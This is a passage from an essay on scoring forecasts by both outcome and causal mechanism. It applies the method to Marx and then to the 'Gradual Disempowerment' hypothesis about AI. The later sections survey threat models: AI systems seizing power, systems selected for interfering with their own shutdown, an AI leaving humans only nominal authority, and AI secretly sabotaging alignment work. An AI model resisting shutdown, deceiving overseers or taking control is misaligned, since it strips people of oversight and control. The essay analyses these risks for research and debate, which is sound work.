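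The first forecaster gave 60 percent to a mechanism that did not occur, which could have misled people who acted on his forecast. One could argue that he deserves to lose for that reason, but neither rule measures the harm, which would depend on what those people were deciding.

### Splitting the score

The probability that an outcome happens through a particular mechanism is the probability of the outcome multiplied by the probability of the mechanism if the outcome happens. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so

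log P(outcome and mechanism) = log P(outcome) + log P(mechanism given outcome)

Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, describes how a forecaster gets the same total score whether they forecast two independent events separately or as a single joint event. An outcome and its mechanism are not independent, but their two scores still add up to the joint score if the forecaster states the mechanism's probability assuming the outcome happens.

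Suppose Forecaster A is fairly confident of an outcome but wrong about how it will happen. Forecaster B is less sure of the outcome but has a better idea of what might cause it.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the outcome | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the actual mechanism, given the outcome | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Probability of both | 0.035 | 0.20 |
| Outcome score | −0.36 | −0.92 |
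| Mechanism score | −3.00 | −0.69 |
| Total score (from unrounded figures) | −3.35 | −1.61 |

A scores better on the outcome but worse overall, because B gave almost six times as much probability to the combination of outcome and mechanism that occurred. If the outcome had not happened, there would have been no mechanism to score. A would have scored log 0.3, or −1.20, and B would have scored log 0.6, or −0.51.

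The difference between two log scores also shows how far a reader should shift trust from one forecaster to the other. According to Bickel, the log score is the only scoring rule consistent with using Bayes factors for this purpose. A Bayes factor is the probability one forecaster gave the result divided by the probability the other gave it. Suppose a reader initially thinks A and B are equally likely to have the right view of the world. The reader should put 64 percent on A after learning the outcome, but only 15 percent after also learning the mechanism.

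The total should not replace the two parts, because someone who only needed to prepare for the outcome was better off listening to A. Mechanism scores depend on how finely the scorer describes the mechanism. If the scorer splits "scarce housing" into scarce land and expensive construction, every forecaster has to divide the same probability between more possibilities, and everyone's score falls. Mechanism scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters judged against the same list of mechanisms.

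### Climate projections

Climate scientists have scored old forecasts in a similar way, though without probabilities. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970. A projection depends on forcing, which is how much greenhouse gases and other influences will disturb the planet's energy balance, and on how strongly temperature responds to it. The modellers were trying to get the response right, and they could not be expected to foresee emissions, which depend on politics, technology and economic growth.

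The researchers first compared projected and observed temperatures over time, and 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with what happened. They then compared the amount of warming per unit of forcing, and 14 were consistent. For example, Nordhaus's 1977 projection was too warm, but its warming per unit of forcing was within the observed range.

Some of the earliest models got the temperature right through errors that offset each other. They assumed the atmosphere adjusts to forcing immediately, ignoring the heat the deep ocean absorbs, so their response tended to be too strong. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so their forcing tended to be too weak. For example, a response 25 percent too strong and a forcing 20 percent too weak would give exactly the right warming. One of these models, published by Mitchell in 1970, passed the test on temperature but failed the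 one on response.

The blog RealClimate calls the accuracy of Sawyer's 1972 projection, the best of the early ones, "somewhat fortuitous". It still concludes that current models are probably right for mostly the right reasons, and the second test is good evidence for this. A scorer who looked only at temperature would have passed Mitchell's projection and failed Nordhaus's.

Climate scientists can separate a model's response from its assumptions about emissions because warming is roughly proportional to forcing. Someone scoring Marx's forecast has no such formula for removing the effect of housing or investment funds, and so has to rely on a judgment about causes.

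### What the result does to the theory

The log score measures the accuracy of a forecaster's probabilities. Separately judging whether the result supports the forecaster's theory requires the probability of the result both if the theory is true and if it is false.

Suppose a theory has a 30 percent chance of being true. The outcome has an 80 percent chance of happening if the theory is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false. Out of 100 worlds, the theory is true in 30, and the outcome happens in 24 of those. The theory is false in 70, and the outcome happens in 28 of those. If all we know is that the outcome happened, the theory is true in 24 of the 52 worlds where it happened, so its probability rises to 46 percent.

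Now suppose we learn that a different mechanism produced the outcome. The outcome arises this way in 3 of the 30 worlds where the theory is true (10 percent) and 21 of the 70 where it is false (30 percent). That leaves 24 worlds, and the theory is true in 3 of them, so its probability has fallen from the original 30 percent to 12.5 percent even though the outcome it predicted occurred.

The probability falls so far because, if the theory were true, its own mechanism would usually have produced the outcome, and another mechanism rarely would have. In the bridge example, learning about the barge only returned the probability of rust to about its starting value. The same would happen here if the other mechanism had a 30 percent chance whether or not the theory was true.

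The theory can even end up more probable than it started. If the other mechanism had a 40 percent chance with the theory true and a 30 percent chance with it false, the theory would end at 36 percent. It would stay at 46 percent only if the other mechanism were twice as likely with the theory true as with it false. A theory can gain in this way when it describes a weakness that many different events could expose. Amalrik's claim that the Soviet Union was fragile is an example, because a fragile state is more likely to collapse after either a botched reform or a war.

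### Residual probability

No forecaster can list every possible mechanism. The residual probability is what a forecaster leaves for the unnamed ones. Under the log score, a forecaster who leaves none will score minus infinity if an unnamed mechanism produces the outcome, and no later success can make up for that. Greenberg, who designed a training program for forecasters, considers this a serious drawback. Metaculus avoids it by accepting only probabilities between 0.1 and 99.9 percent on yes-or-no questions.

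Even within those limits, leaving too little probability for surprises can lower a forecaster's score sharply. A forecaster who raises a probability from 99 to 99.9 percent gains 0.009 if he is right and loses 2.3 if he is wrong. A forecaster who is almost sure of one mechanism therefore gives up very little by leaving a few percent for surprises.

The opposite mistake is to assign all of an outcome's probability to the residual category. Suppose a forecaster gives an outcome a 70 percent chance "by whatever means". If the scorer accepts "whatever means" as a mechanism, its probability given the outcome is 100 percent, and the forecaster gets a perfect mechanism score without naming a specific mechanism.

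To prevent this, the scorer can draw up one list of mechanisms for all forecasters, including a category for everything else, and spread each forecaster's residual evenly over the categories they did not name. With five categories, "by whatever means" becomes 20 percent for each and scores −1.61 on the mechanism, the score of someone who knows nothing about it. Metaculus uses the same comparison in its Baseline score, which is zero for a forecaster who gives every option an equal chance.

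Relative to this baseline, the forecaster who said "by whatever means" scores zero for the mechanism and keeps full credit for the outcome. Forecaster B gains 0.92 for the mechanism, and Forecaster A loses 1.39. A does worse than someone who named no mechanism, which is reasonable because A's readers would have prepared for the wrong cause.

The number of categories is somewhat arbitrary. With ten instead of five, a forecaster who knows nothing scores −2.30, but the baseline also falls, so the forecaster still earns zero relative to it. However, a scorer could lower the baseline to flatter a particular forecaster by adding categories that nobody takes seriously, so it is best to fix the list before anyone knows the result.

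### Forecasts without a date

An event with a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year, independently of other years, has about a 10 percent chance of happening within a decade. The chance that it doesn't happen for a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, so it has about a 63 percent chance of happening in that time.

A forecaster who leaves out the date is making a much easier prediction. Suppose he gives the event a 90 percent chance within ten years, and it happens. He scores −0.11, while someone who knew only the yearly rate scores −2.35. If he gives it a 90 percent chance within a century instead, he still scores −0.11, but the person who knew only the yearly rate scores −0.46, so most of the forecaster's advantage disappears.

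A longer period also gives other mechanisms more time to produce the outcome. If three rival mechanisms each have an independent 1 percent chance a year of producing it, there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one will do so within a century, even if the forecaster's own mechanism never operates. This is one reason to be wary of a forecast like Marx's, which had more than a century to come true.

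The 63 percent depends on the years being independent. Suppose instead that the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or zero. The risk for the first year is still 1 percent, but the chance over a century is only 43 percent. A long period adds less to a forecaster's chance of being right when the same unknown condition affects every year.

A forecast with no deadline can come true but can never fail, because anyone who checks it can only conclude that it has not happened yet. Metaculus has a milder version of this problem with questions such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. Such a question can end early only with a yes, so forecasters could gain by starting near 100 percent and lowering their figure as the deadline approaches. Metaculus prevents this by scoring forecasts over the full planned period even if the question ends early, which is like treating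 each day as a separate question. For slow changes in an economy, a scorer could ask a separate question for each decade.

If an old forecast has no date, the scorer has to supply a deadline and should say how much the score depends on it. Amalrik's forecast fails if the deadline is 1984, the year in his title, but succeeds if it is the end of 1991.

### Mechanisms that overlap

Several mechanisms often contribute to one outcome, and the same mechanism can go by several names. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) describes a betting market on why the board of the AI company OpenAI had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Users could add their own answers, and many of these barely differed, such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative". Most of the leading answers eventually amounted to the same explanation, that Altman had manipulated the board in order to remove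 one of its members. The bettors had reached a clear conclusion, but their bets were spread over so many answers that the graph was meaningless.

The person running the market promised to count every true answer as true, which rewarded vagueness because vaguer answers are more likely to be true. Astral Codex Ten recommends a short list of mutually exclusive answers, including "other", but warns that if the real explanation is not on the list, everything falls under "other" and the market becomes useless.

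Another market on the same question apparently let its creator divide the credit, for instance 90 percent to one cause and 10 percent to another. A scorer can treat mechanisms in the same way. If mechanism i produced a share sᵢ of the effect, and the forecaster expected it to produce a share qᵢ, then

mechanism score = s₁ log q₁ + s₂ log q₂ + …

Suppose housing caused 60 percent of a rise in the capital share and dominant firms caused 40 percent. A forecaster who expected 5 percent from housing and 15 percent from dominant firms scores 0.6 × log 0.05 + 0.4 × log 0.15, which is −2.56. Another who expected 50 and 20 percent scores −1.06. Even a forecaster who named the exact shares would score −0.67, so the other two scores should be compared with −0.67 rather than zero.

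This version is also proper, since forecasters do best on average by stating the shares they expect. But it loses some information, because a forecaster who is sure that housing will cause half of the rise gives the same answer as one who thinks it is equally likely to cause all of it or none.

Assigning each cause a share of the outcome also makes no sense when two causes work only together. If large firms grew because cheap credit let them buy rivals and economies of scale made the purchases worthwhile, removing either cause would have prevented the growth. Each would then seem to account for all of it, so the combination should be its own category.

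### Who judges the mechanism

Experts often disagree about the mechanism, but scoring it separately can keep that disagreement from affecting the outcome score. People who dispute why production became concentrated can still agree on the tax figures, and therefore on every forecaster's outcome score.

The judge can also weight the scores by his confidence in the mechanism. Suppose he is only 60 percent sure that the mechanism favoured by Forecaster B was the real one. He can calculate each forecaster's score for the case where it was and the case where it was not, then weight the two results by 60 and 40 percent. A scores −3.35 if B's favoured mechanism was real and −0.41 if it was not, because A had given the other mechanisms 95 percent. B scores −1.61 either way, having given 50 percent to each possibility. A's weighted average is −2.17, so B is still ahead.

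B stays ahead as long as the judge is at least 41 percent sure of B's mechanism. Two judges who are 50 and 90 percent sure of it would both rank B's forecast higher, even though they disagree about the cause. If the judges' probabilities are on opposite sides of 41 percent, the scorer should report that the ranking is unsettled.

None of this corrects for a judge who is confident and wrong. Several judges with different opinions would help, especially if they read descriptions of the mechanisms without knowing who wrote them.

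### An illustrative score for Marx

Marx gave no probabilities, so any score for him depends on probabilities that someone else supplies. A single score would look far more exact than it is. A range is more honest, with one score if Marx is read as a cautious forecaster and another if he is read as a confident one. He writes confidently but qualifies his general law, so there is some support for both readings.

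The scores below rest on the following assumptions:

- **Deadlines.** The forecasts fall due when the best data end, which is 2010 for the capital share and 2018 for the rest.
- **Outcomes.** The cautious Marx gives each outcome a 60 percent chance, and the confident Marx gives it 95 percent.
- **Mechanisms for the growth of large firms.** There are four categories. The cautious Marx gives 60 percent to the advantages of size, including mergers and credit, and 20 percent to reinvested profits. The confident Marx gives them 70 and 25 percent. Each splits what is left equally between productivity that does not come from size and everything else.
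- **Mechanisms for the capital share.** The cautious Marx gives 40 percent each to accumulation and dominant firms, and the confident Marx gives 47.5 percent each. Each splits what is left equally between scarce housing and everything else.
- **Actual causes.** The advantages of size caused half of the concentration of production, and productivity that does not come from size caused the other half. Housing caused the whole rise in the capital share, as it did on average in the G7 between 1948 and 2010.

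The halves in the last item are a guess, because no study has divided the rise in concentration between these two causes. Also, Marx implied the forecast of a rising capital share but did not state it.

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Cautious Marx: outcome | Cautious Marx: mechanism | Confident Marx: outcome | Confident Marx: mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest firms hold a growing share of production | Yes | −0.51 | −1.41 | −0.05 | −2.02 |
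| The capital share rises | Yes | −0.51 | −2.30 | −0.05 | −3.69 |
| The owners of capital become fewer | No | −0.92 | – | −3.00 | – |
| Workers take capital from its owners | No | −0.92 | – | −3.00 | – |

Someone who knew nothing would score −0.69 on each outcome by giving it a 50 percent chance, and −1.39 on each mechanism by giving the four categories 25 percent each.

On the growth of large firms, the cautious Marx does about as well on the mechanism as someone who knew nothing, and the confident Marx does worse. This result depends heavily on the guess about how much of the rise was caused by the advantages of size. The cautious Marx does better than someone who knew nothing if that share is above 51 percent, and the confident Marx does if it is above 69 percent. At 80 percent, they get respectable scores of −0.87 and −1.02.

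His mechanism for the capital share does badly on either reading, and also if we look only at the recovery since the 1970s, when dominant firms probably played a part. If they caused half of that rise and housing caused the other half, the cautious Marx scores −1.61 and the confident Marx −2.22, both still worse than ignorance. This is the firmest result in the exercise, because only a very different view of the evidence would reverse it.

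The outcome scores depend on which forecasts we include. Over all four forecasts, the cautious Marx totals −2.85 and the confident Marx −6.09, against −2.77 for someone who knew nothing. If we kept only the two successes, the confident Marx would look like an excellent forecaster, with a total of −0.10 against −1.39 for someone who knew nothing.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulation to show how misleading such a selection can be. Over 10,000 simulated observations, it compares a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every one of that forecaster's predictions. The good forecaster missed by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. But among roughly the highest 5 percent of observations, the extremist missed by only 1.16 and the good forecaster by 1.35. People who judge forecasters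 only after a disaster will therefore tend to favour those who always predict one.

The same suspicion applies to Marx, whose forecast of concentration interests people partly because it came true. Few people now read the other writers of his time whose confident forecasts failed. A fair test would include those writers and assign probabilities to their forecasts by the same method.

Marx derived all four forecasts from one theory, so adding up their outcome scores as if they were independent also overstates the evidence.

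## Gradual disempowerment through causes its authors did not describe

Unlike Marx's forecast, some forecasts about AI are still unresolved, so we can decide in advance which causes would count as the ones the forecasters named. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) sets out the hypothesis that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, without a coordinated seizure of power. People could also lose their influence in several other ways, some of which would lead to nearly the same outcome.

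### The six claims

AI researchers call an AI system aligned if it does what the people responsible for it want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to whole economies and governments, which are aligned if they produce what people want. Their argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
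2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
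5. The systems depend on each other, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse. For example, money buys political influence, which brings in more money.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people will probably be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The sixth claim describes the outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to be permanent. The others describe the mechanism, and competition drives it. If a company keeps people in jobs that AI does faster and more cheaply, it loses customers to competitors that use AI, and a government that insists on human officials may fall behind its rivals. The outcome in the sixth claim could come about without anyone wanting it and "without any coordinated power-seeking".

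Changes in the economy, the state and culture then reinforce each other. Once AI does most of the work, people earn less, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A government that taxes AI companies and staffs its offices and army with AI can ignore its citizens. AI also produces much of what people read and watch. In the past, an idea that made its followers unproductive tended to die out with them, but an economy that does not need productive people would no longer stop such ideas from spreading.

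Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of everything, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot secure what they need to live. A scorer should treat these as separate outcomes, because the first could happen without the second.

Even then, the outcome is hard to define. The LessWrong user GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, defines it as humanity losing any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. Four of the paper's authors mentored his project. One commenter, Davidmanheim, objects that nobody has said how much control people have now. In a liberal democracy, a majority cannot reliably make a company switch off a particular data centre. Another, Vladimir Nesov, asks which civilisation the definition refers to, because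 humans might run a rich society of their own within a larger one that AI runs.

The paper's authors also differ about when the mechanism starts. In the same discussion, David Krueger leans towards seeing it as a continuation of older trends, in which technologies that process information and model people help to turn money into influence. He suggests that algorithmic trading and marketing may already be doing this. He says his co-author David Duvenaud would stress that things change once humans become redundant, which would put the decisive step in the future.

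A fair description of the mechanism should leave room for both views. In that description, competition leads organisations to replace people, and organisations that no longer need people serve them less, all without a plan. This excludes both a coup and an AI system that schemes to take control.

### A few people keep the power

In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) considers whether AI could concentrate power much further than it is today. At present no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent.

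A small group could take power in a coup. GideonF points out that a dictator could stay in office indefinitely if the government no longer had to worry about disobedient soldiers, protests or strikes. A small group could also end up with all the power without seeking it. If AI runs most organisations, the only people with influence may be those who can still switch it off, such as a board that can shut down an AI chief executive.

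Neither case matches the outcome in the 2025 paper, because some humans remain in control. GideonF counts power concentration as a path to permanent disempowerment, but by his own definition humanity has not lost its influence as long as a dictator still has some. The outcome would match if the few later handed their power to AI systems, for instance because a dictator trusted an AI system more than any human successor. For everyone else the difference is small, since they have no say whether a few humans or AI systems are in control.

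The slower route matches the mechanism well, except that a few people benefit, but a coup does not match it at all. *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar's post introducing her article, describes existing work on coups, gradual disempowerment and the "intelligence curse" as covering only part of the possibilities. The intelligence curse is the idea that states lose their reason to look after citizens whose labour they do not need. The post also lists the relative importance of these three among the things Hadshar wishes people understood better.

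### AI systems seek power

The main rival forecast is that AI systems will deliberately take control. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines a takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment, so disempowerment is part of the definition. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, summarises the worry as AI disempowering humanity "in a permanent and catastrophic fashion". The same words could describe the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues forecast.

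A takeover would match the outcome but not the mechanism, because someone or something would have sought power. GideonF imagines a less clear case, in which AI systems are indifferent to being switched off but some have goals that happen to interfere with shutdown. Those systems stay on longer and developers build more like them, until after many generations people can no longer turn AI off. Selection would have produced the power-seeking, so the early steps resemble those in the 2025 paper, but the last step does not.

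*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a scenario without competition, in which a single AI system aims at human welfare but could achieve that goal almost as well if people could no longer overrule it. The system therefore has reason to leave them with authority in name only. Nobody gave the AI a bad goal, but limiting competition between companies would not prevent this outcome, so it does not match the mechanism in the 2025 paper either.

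### Governments chase visible crises

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) begins with the tendency of governments to deal with visible crises and neglect slow dangers. AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make this worse. A government may spend its money on a visible employment crisis even when it knows that preventing an economic collapse matters far more.

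People then lose the ability to make decisions themselves. An economist who could forecast the collapse leaves because emergencies keep interrupting the work. Human debate looks slow and expensive beside AI, so officials delegate more decisions, and eventually too few people know enough to take them back. Elections continue but decide very little, while the AI keeps pursuing values that people specified decades earlier.

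The outcome and some of the intermediate steps match, since institutions bypass people to save time and money, but the initial cause is different. Sahoo's remedies include protected budgets for prevention and a requirement that people debate certain decisions themselves. These might protect a government from the process he describes, but they would not stop companies from replacing workers to cut costs.

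Sahoo calls short-sighted policy the primary mechanism of gradual disempowerment, but his evidence is a numerical simulation in a short workshop paper. In the simulation, human ability falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. These numbers follow from the equations he chose, and a simulation of one set of causes cannot show that those causes matter more than others.

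### People fight over AI

All these accounts assume that people fail to stop the process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this implausible. He examines the 2025 paper and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI add up until society collapses. Both include feedback that makes matters worse, but neither includes negative feedback, in which harm provokes a response that reduces it. In both, society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition".

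Jedlička blames this on technological determinism, the assumption that technology follows its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers an image from Alex Roland's *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

People also respond to what they expect to happen. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail and withdraw their money, the bank fails. People who expect AI to make them powerless may organise against it long before it could do so. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, whether or not it ever arrives.

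Conflict could prevent the outcome or cause it. A mass movement might force governments to keep people in charge of important decisions, which would make the forecast wrong. Or a government at war might hurriedly give AI control of its army and never regain it. That would match the forecast outcome, but the loss would be sudden and caused by war, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow process that can happen in peacetime.

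The 2025 paper's second and third claims partly answer Jedlička. Strikes and mutinies work because employers need workers and governments need soldiers, so resistance becomes less effective as AI replaces both. But this only explains why late resistance would fail, and Jedlička expects people to resist before or during the spread of AI, when they would still have most of their bargaining power. His criticism therefore casts more doubt on whether the process will get that far than on what would happen if it did. He does not say how likely resistance is to succeed, and he offers his historical examples only as illustrations.

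### What the 2025 paper would earn

The table shows how much credit of each kind Kulveit and colleagues would deserve in each case.

| What happens | Accuracy | Skill | Support | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition replaces people as described | Full | Much | Strong | Good |
| Most people drift out of power and a few keep it | For most people, but not for humanity | Some | Partial | Mostly good |
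| A few people seize power | For most people, but not for humanity | Little | Little | Poor |
| AI seeks power and takes it | Full | Little, unless people were already dispensable | Little, with the same exception | Poor on what to prevent |
| Short-sighted policy hands decisions to AI | Full | Some | Partial | Fair |
| Resistance stops the process | None | Unclear | Unclear | Excellent if the forecast prompted the resistance |

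The exception for a takeover comes from an online discussion of the paper. If the economy still needed people, a badly misaligned AI might do limited damage, just as even terrible governments have mostly not killed a large fraction of their citizens. An AI system might succeed in taking over only because people had become dispensable. Kulveit and colleagues would then resemble Amalrik, who saw a real weakness in the Soviet Union but was wrong about what would expose it. They would deserve much less credit for a sudden takeover that happened while people still did most of the work.

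In the last row, the forecast would be inaccurate but useful, like that of the engineer whose city replaced the rusty cables. But its usefulness would be hard to prove, because the process might have stopped without the paper.

The paper is also limited as guidance because people who accept its argument may not know what to do next. Duvenaud himself calls gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" than work on treacherous turns, in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to take control.

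### Tom Davidson's critique

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end in power concentration. He knows of no version that avoids both and is as plausible as a coup or a takeover by power-seeking AI. He presents his comments as rough notes after a couple of days with the paper.

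On the economy, he argues that people would lose their wages but some would still own capital, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, people can cheaply make more AI until competition pushes those wages down to what it costs to run the systems, leaving the AI systems nothing to save. If they still earned more than that, governments could tax over half of it and give the money to people.

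People with money would also decide which culture sells, even if AI made most of it. Some people would fall for products that exploit their weaknesses, as he thinks some do with TikTok now. But they would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

Davidson agrees that a state would have less reason to serve citizens whose labour it did not need, but he thinks this would strengthen the people at the top. Perhaps a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. They could ask truthful, aligned AI advisers, far more intelligent than themselves, whether their policies were leading to disaster, and they are few enough to agree on a change. He cannot see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would then lose their power.

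Davidson also doubts that AI would stay half aligned for long. The most distinctive version of the hypothesis needs AI that does not seek power but still serves people badly. People could set millions of these systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human. If the systems were reasonably well aligned, they would make progress, and each improvement would help with the next. If they secretly sabotaged the work, that would be the familiar scenario of AI seeking power. Davidson admits that a middle state might persist, for instance if alignment gets harder as AI becomes more capable.

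Two of his objections concern what people should do. A slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, so he sees less need to work on it now. He also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent. In this second objection, he questions whether the outcome is bad but doesn't dispute the forecast.

Davidson guesses that humans losing all power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Suppose that a catastrophe from misaligned AI always disempowers everyone and is the only other way humans could lose all power. Someone who learned only that all humans had lost their influence should then think there is about a 9 percent chance that it happened despite alignment being solved.

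He finds the hypothesis much more convincing as an explanation of how most people could lose influence while those who own capital and control AI keep theirs. Compared with a deliberate power grab, he writes, "the outcome is similar" but "the mechanism is very different", because the elite would only have to let competition and cultural change continue.

Davidson also tries to make the best case for the paper. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several rival powers. People who use misaligned AI get ahead of those who don't, even though the AI diverts more than 99 percent of the value to its own ends. People come to believe that AI deserves its share, and they prefer assistants that flatter them to ones that warn them. Rival countries can't make a deal because none can check another's AI without seeing its secrets. In a variant where alignment is solved, companies could sell truthful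 AI but don't, because it makes them look bad. He finds both stories coherent, and the variant more convincing than he expected, but still thinks such large changes are unlikely.

### The authors' replies

Jan Kulveit replies in the discussion that much depends on what alignment means. In one sense, an aligned AI system does what its developer wants and approves, and settles conflicts between those wants without doing anything terrible. Kulveit says that in this sense, the convincing versions of his hypothesis neither require misaligned AI nor end in power concentration. If alignment instead means carrying out the considered wishes of all humanity, he agrees that they require misalignment. This is a small concession, since AI that did what humanity wanted would hardly disempower it. Davidson accepts the clarification but not the conclusion. Even if AI were aligned only in the first sense,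 he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

On the economy, Kulveit replies that property is safe only while a state enforces ownership, and taxes help people only if the state passes the revenue on to them. People without wages would therefore depend heavily on the state. Someone answering on his behalf adds that a worker who loses his savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Kulveit also warns that income can belong to people in name only. For example, British officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century, but the monarch now has almost no say in how much they collect or where it goes.

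He thinks Davidson's view of culture relies too much on economics, because culture shapes what people want. For example, he says anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence Elon Musk's opinions, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people behind them. Davidson replies that humans would still own the AI systems that produced culture.

Kulveit replies that the people at the top of the state have less power than their titles suggest. He expects AI inside an institution to serve the institution rather than its current leader. If a government's AI were loyal to the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would fight. Humans would end up approving whatever the AI recommended if it were loyal to the state instead. Davidson asks why leaders who saw this coming would not change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal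 to the state would not pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's answer explains why a leader's power is limited, but it does not fully explain why all the leaders would fail to act.

Both Kulveit and Duvenaud use the British monarchy as an analogy. Duvenaud told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that kings began with absolute power and ended as figureheads with little freedom to act. A commenter on Davidson's notes objects that this change involved violence. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. The commenter says British kings gave up the rest of their power peacefully only after these events, and thinks the equivalent would be AI violently taking over some countries while others surrendered. The commenter agrees with Kulveit and Duvenaud that the kings lost their power, but disagrees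 about how. If the commenter is right, the example supports a forecast of takeover at least as well as one of gradual disempowerment.

Another of the paper's authors objects that Davidson treats the economy, culture and the state separately, when the paper argues that trouble in one spreads to the others. Davidson replies that all three start in good order, so they might equally keep each other that way. The co-author also suggests that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and AI then replaces them. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the rest, because they need power in the short term to have any later.

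The same co-author mainly worries that safe AI will perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competition will stop people from using safe AI even if engineers know how to build it. Davidson would then be partly right, because the AI in use would be misaligned. But competition would still be the initial cause, as the paper claims.

### Do many paths make the outcome likely?

Someone in the discussion of Davidson's notes says that a friend described gradual disempowerment as "indefinite pessimism". It is vaguer than misalignment about what will go wrong, but on this view it is also a more robust reason to expect trouble. A reply compares humanity to someone playing a chess master, who can be sure of losing without knowing how. The argument seems to be:

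1. People could permanently lose their influence in many ways.
2. Blocking one of these ways leaves the others open.
3. The loss is therefore likely even if each particular account of it is doubtful.

GideonF's list of eight paths is a good source for the first step. It includes power concentration, takeover by misaligned AI and drift in an AI-made culture. People might also give up control of AI voluntarily because they think it has moral rights, or pass laws that forbid switching it off. They might depend on AI too much to shut it down. Organisations that never overrule their AI might outcompete those that do, and countries might never coordinate well enough to escape. GideonF assumes in all eight cases that engineers know how to build AI that people can switch off. *The Veto Variable* considers just two routes, competition and a single AI system, and similarly concludes that the end state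 deserves more concern than any one way of reaching it.

The combined risk depends on how the paths are related. Suppose there are five, each with a 10 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 41 percent. Now suppose all five need AI that can do nearly all human work, and that this AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving. If it arrives, each path has an independent 20 percent chance. Each path still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to 34 percent. If the paths always occur together or not at all, it is only 10 percent. GideonF expects strong interactions, so one path may open others, but a single success, such as good coordination between countries, could also close several.

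Some paths also prevent others. A dictator who controls all AI will try to stop it from replacing him, and a sudden takeover ends any gradual process. Zvi calls gradual disempowerment the baseline if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first (*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*). Power concentration leaves some humans in control, so adding its probability to those of the other paths mixes two outcomes.

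The argument also includes only the ways to fail. Jedlička would point to regulation, protest and public refusal, and it would not be hard to list eight ways people keep their influence. The chess comparison depends on humanity's opponent being a master. We expect a chess master to win because of a long record of wins, and AI has no such record against whole societies.

The existence of many possible paths to disempowerment is some reason to take that outcome seriously, since refuting one account does not refute the others. But it does not support any particular mechanism. Each additional path makes disempowerment more likely, but also makes it less likely that competitive replacement was the cause if disempowerment happens.

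The outcome alone would also barely distinguish gradual disempowerment from a takeover. Suppose a reader considers the two hypotheses equally likely, and thinks permanent disempowerment has a 40 percent chance if the gradual hypothesis is right and a 35 percent chance if the takeover hypothesis is right. After permanent disempowerment happens, the reader should give the gradual hypothesis a probability of only 53 percent. The events leading up to it would be much more informative. Companies and governments openly replacing people for years would fit the 2025 paper, whereas AI systems concealing their plans would fit a takeover.

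As with the capital share, the right remedy depends on the mechanism. Alignment research may prevent a takeover but does not stop companies from replacing people. Zvi expects gradual disempowerment even if AI is aligned to its users and developers. Rules that reduce competition would not stop a coup, and might help one if they left a single company in charge.

### Where the comparison with capital fails

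A contemporary of Marx could have argued that owners of capital would do well by one of many paths. Larger firms might produce more cheaply, land might become scarce, or the rich might save more than the poor. That forecast would have been right about the rise in capital's share of income since the 1970s, but too vague to help anyone choose a policy.

The comparison with Marx fails on whether people can check the forecast later. Economists could examine his forecast a century later because tax offices had kept publishing figures and economists were free to read them. If people permanently lose their influence, there may be nobody left to compare the forecast with what happened, or nobody who can act on the answer.

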